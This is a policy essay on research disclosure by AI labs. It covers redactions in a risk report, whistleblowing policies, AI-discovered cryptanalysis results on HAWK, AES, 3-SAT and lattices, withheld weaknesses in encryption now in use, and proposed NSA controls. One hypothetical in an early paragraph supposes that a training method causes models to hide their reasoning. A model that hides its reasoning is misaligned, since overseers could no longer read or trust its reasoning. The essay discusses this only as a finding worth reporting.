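Anthropic has already done something like this with a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. It made five cuts and gave a reason for each, and METR (2026) read the missing passages to check those reasons. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property, but METR found that one of those contained none and was merely commercially sensitive. It thought the fifth, labelled as a matter of public safety, also concerned the company's own security. METR concluded that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the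 risk. This neutral check gave the public good reason to believe that the cuts didn't conceal bad news.

DeepMind's embargo at least has a deadline, so the author knows when the paper can appear. Each time the company wants an extension, the possibility that a competitor could still use the paper should be a less convincing reason to grant it.

Companies need a separate way to share safety findings, because ordinary review can take months and a manager may block the findings for commercial reasons. If researchers find that a common training method causes models to hide their reasoning, they should be able to tell the company's safety staff and an outside evaluator immediately, and the evaluator should be free to warn other labs.

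If that route fails, employees can go to a regulator or the press, but they need to know what protection they have. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) reports that, in July 2025, OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had published its policy. More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign asking the others to publish theirs. Without seeing those policies, outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies would protect a researcher who reported that managers had blocked a safety paper.

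## AI-discovered weaknesses in encryption, 2026

In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI published several of the results in full but withheld the ones that affect encryption in everyday use, and apparently the public didn't know for months that those results existed.

Most of the web relies on RSA or on elliptic curves, a newer kind of public-key cryptography with shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer, could break both. Nobody has built one yet, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards in the US, has approved "post-quantum" replacements that should resist it. In June President Trump gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to the replacements and until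 2035 to finish, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In October, *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that NIST planned to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030.

### The results the labs published

On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos had found. The more important attack was on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method of signing messages. Nobody used HAWK yet, but it was fairly far along in the evaluation for a future standard, according to the cryptographer Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*.

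The attack on HAWK roughly halves its bits of security, so a version that should take about 2^128 operations to break would take about 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times less work. HAWK's designers could restore the security by doubling the size of the keys, but this would reduce its efficiency, which was the main reason to use it. Anthropic's code broke a weakened version, which the designers had provided as a challenge, in a few hours. Green was most concerned that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, just tools that cryptographers already had.

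The second attack was on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

Publishing both attacks was an easy decision. Nobody depended on HAWK or shortened AES, so criminals gained nothing, and the people who choose future standards learned of a flaw in HAWK before companies had built the scheme into products.

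In October both labs refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has *n* statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions each involving three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any combination of true and false values meets all the conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Researchers knew faster methods, but under the hypothesis even the best possible one would take about 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed *c* above zero. The labs found algorithms for which the exponent in the number of steps grows more slowly than *n*.

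OpenAI released its proof on 26 October. Within days, Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. If OpenAI had tried to keep the result secret, Anthropic could have published it anyway. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

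CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports in a footnote that by the end of November researchers had used OpenAI's refutation to build theoretical attacks on one kind of post-quantum encryption. A reviewer in October might reasonably have concluded that a theorem about logic puzzles was not dangerous.

### How the lattice review worked

Anthropic's next results concerned NIST's post-quantum standards themselves, and this time the company asked outsiders to look at them first.

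A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems like this. Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure. This structure makes them efficient, but attackers can also try to exploit it.

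On 16 November Anthropic sent a collection of results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body that advises on how to disclose such discoveries. According to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026), CIRG had 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, all serving in a personal capacity, and its website didn't mention any formal authority. Anthropic also showed the results to the US government.

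Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) summarizes a more detailed account of the process by Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. The summary is AI-written and therefore a weaker source. By Drake's account, two researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, had started the effort to bring AI labs, NIST and academics together. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then gave them about 26 results from an unreleased model. Anthropic planned to publish on 25 November but postponed twice, and four papers came out on 30 November.

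The most important result was an attack that would run on a quantum computer. A structured lattice consists of blocks of size *n*. For a fixed number of blocks, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), or 2^((log *n*)²), with logarithms to base 2. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, the exponent rises from 8² = 64 to 9² = 81, an increase of about a quarter, whereas in an ordinary exponential attack it would double. Cryptographers had expected larger blocks to add much more security than this.

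However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by adding blocks. The formula also leaves out constants, which in this case are enormous. CIRG's members used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. They found that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far less computation, but still much more than anyone can perform.

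CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon but still recommended moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the old systems. It advised users to choose the highest security level they could support and to combine systems that rely on different mathematics, so that one discovery wouldn't break both. It also wanted AI labs to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried. This is useful because a failed attack is good evidence of security only if the attacker made a serious effort.

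The review took two weeks, and readers got an expert assessment on the same day as the papers. CIRG apparently had no power to stop publication, like the NSA's voluntary reviewers in the 1980s. Its members wanted the papers published, so we don't know what would have happened if they had disagreed with Anthropic.

The reviewers did less well at keeping the work confidential. Drake said it leaked accidentally because the group was too large and used Slack, a workplace messaging service, instead of an encrypted app. By the weekend of 28 November, people online were claiming that a lab had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Then a security researcher at Anthropic posted a link to the new website of CIRG, a group meant to give calm advice, which listed a statement as "Forthcoming". He explained that CIRG was independent and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything,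 but its launch had already fed the rumours.

When the papers came out, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be 'Nothingburger' in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the computers needed for the attack didn't exist. Two days later, the public learned that the labs had found something else.

### What the labs withheld

On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement, published by the NSA, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, and didn't name any algorithms.

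The NSA also told the owners of national security systems, which handle the government's most sensitive information, to move to post-quantum encryption faster. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice in their own statement. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects these announcements and a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

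A day later NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old standards. It said it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The security expert Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this assessment seems to refer to the published lattice papers and that NIST didn't discuss the private discoveries.

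The labs gave a fuller account on 5 December, in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The labs had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used encryption. They didn't name the algorithms, and said they wouldn't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

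| Result, 2026 | Who could suffer from an attack now | What the labs published |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | Nobody, since HAWK wasn't in use | The attack |
| Attack on shortened AES | Nobody, since the full cipher has more rounds | The attack |
| Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Nobody directly | The proofs |
| Attack on structured lattices | Nobody, since the attack costs too much | Four papers, after outside review |
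| Weaknesses in encryption now in use | Users of the affected systems, if someone develops a practical attack | The existence of the weaknesses |

The labs consistently published attacks unless they could plausibly threaten somebody soon. This fits a safety motive better than a commercial one, because an attack on the internet's encryption would have been one of the most celebrated results in computer science, and withholding it doesn't help either company sell a better chatbot. The motive for withholding the dates is less clear. It may deny adversaries a clue about how much work the discovery took, but it also prevents users from finding out how long they went without a warning.

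Several people have guessed which algorithms are affected.

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers.
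- The security writer Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of those curves, was broken, but noted that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people.

None of this is confirmed. The NSA doesn't claim in its guidance that anyone has broken the listed algorithms, and none of them had its approval for national security systems. Matishak and Martin also note that the agency suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought a practical attack on such keys was close. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advice.

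### The pauses and the proposed rules

Most of what is known about the private discussions comes from unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) dates the first conversations between the labs and the government to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government then asked them to pause this work.

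VandeHei wasn't sure that every lab had complied. Two sources told Reuters the same day that all three had (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). They said Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. If so, Anthropic published its lattice papers at the end of November despite the pause.

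Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the labs' work. A pause would protect against this better than asking the labs to keep their results secret, because China can't steal an attack that nobody has developed.

Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA has proposed to the companies for future research.

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
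- The NSA would get a "first look" at any significant code-breaking result that researchers found with AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. They would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s. The government often requires clearances for contractors who handle its secrets, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

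The clearance rule would cause the most trouble. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, so they would have to seek exemptions or restrict the work to American staff. One source said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

If a "first look" gave the NSA 30 days to comment before the lab told NIST and the makers of the affected software, the delay would be short and the agency might catch dangerous details. But if the NSA could hold a result indefinitely, it could use the weakness to read other people's messages in the meantime. None of the reports mentions a deadline or a right of appeal.

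According to VandeHei, the administration has also privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei still calls the handling of the encryption discoveries smart and proactive. It may have been, but if the requests stay private, outsiders can't tell whether the labs are cooperating freely or out of fear of what the government might do to their next model.

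### Who should decide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast broadcast on 6 December that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". There is a good argument for this: either lab could have published its findings alone, and neither could know what foreign intelligence services had already discovered, so somebody had to coordinate the labs. Altman also called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, so his argument doesn't necessarily apply to other AI research.

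The objection is to the part of the government that is deciding. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a weakness in widely used encryption helps one of its missions and harms the other. The US has a formal procedure for weighing these interests when officials learn of a security flaw, but Soghoian thinks it is biased. He also asks whether the NSA, which says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, already knew about weaknesses that had always existed, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

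The NSA's behaviour in December doesn't fit the suspicion that it only wanted to exploit the flaws. An agency with that aim would have tried to keep everyone quiet, but VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, and Soghoian admits that it has been the most useful source of technical information. Still, it couldn't have stayed silent indefinitely, because employees of at least two companies knew about the flaws and rumours were spreading.

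Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government, and academic cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk. As he understands it, those who know the details now have promised to keep them secret and would risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke. NIST has no code-breaking mission, so people would have less reason to doubt its advice. But it would still need the NSA's help, and so far NIST has disclosed less than the NSA.

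Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts delays in publication but not in research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports "responsible disclosure" when a discovery could threaten systems in use, since people need time to assess it and respond. But Goldwasser argues that encryption earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is sound regardless. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it approvingly in their joint statement, which suggests they aren't happy with the pause.

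The strongest evidence on Goldwasser's side is that two labs found the weaknesses separately, so a third probably can too. Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. This comparison is rough, because a lead in general ability isn't the same as a lead in code-breaking. But if American labs stop looking while others continue, someone who won't report the next weakness may well find it first.

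A ban on looking for weaknesses therefore seems worse than a limit on publishing them. A short pause while the labs improve their security and agree on whom to tell is easier to defend, but this one has no announced end date.

### A warning without details

The agencies and the labs announced that weaknesses exist without describing them, hoping to help defenders without helping attackers. In response, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The speed matters because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and switching to better encryption won't protect messages they have already copied.

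But the warning also caused alarm. The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. Soghoian worries that companies will rush the change and take down important systems. He compares the change to the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, except that this time companies don't have years to plan and test.

A vague warning also makes it hard to decide what to fix first. Suppose a hospital has ten systems that use RSA and two that use 256-bit elliptic curves. If Valsorda's guess is right, the hospital should start with those two, but it has no official reason to. A foreign intelligence agency can study the NSA's list as closely as Valsorda did. So leaving out the details may keep the hospital uninformed while doing little to hold back the most capable attackers.

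In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) argues that journalists and commentators should have waited for the researchers to finish before discussing the lattice papers, and that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate." This is good advice when the wait is two weeks and ends with published papers and an expert assessment, but it is harder to follow if nobody has said when, or whether, the details will appear.

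The agencies could have reduced the confusion by naming the affected algorithms and roughly estimating the cost of an attack, while keeping the method secret. Other labs would then have known where to point their models, but only a few kinds of public-key encryption are widely used, so this wouldn't have saved them much searching. The labs could also show outsiders that a weakness is real by breaking a small test key that someone else has chosen. Anthropic did something similar with the weakened version of HAWK.

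### Why a training advance is different

The labs can identify who is at risk from a weakness in encryption and warn them, and in this case those people can switch to a replacement that already exists. Secrecy also need only be temporary, because once nearly everyone has switched, the labs can publish their methods with much less risk, although some old messages will still be exposed.

Unlike a weakness in encryption, a better method of training reasoning models usually has no potential victims to warn and no replacement for them to install. If OpenAI announced that it had found a much better form of reinforcement learning but couldn't describe it, nobody would be safer, and every rival would start looking for it. A weakness in RSA can be published safely once the last website stops using RSA, but no similar event makes it safe to publish a training method. A lab that wants to delay publication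 therefore has to choose a date itself, and its commercial interests will favour a late one.

The two kinds of discovery are connected, however, because better training produced the models that found the weaknesses. A lab can keep an attack on elliptic curves secret, but if it publishes the training method, other labs may build models that find the same attack. This gives labs a more specific safety reason to withhold a training method than a general fear of misuse, but the reason lasts only until people have replaced the vulnerable encryption.

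Even if every American lab stopped publishing its training methods, other developers would probably have models that could find the weaknesses long before most of the old encryption was gone. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, while Anthropic and OpenAI need until 2027 to protect their own systems and federal agencies have until 2035.
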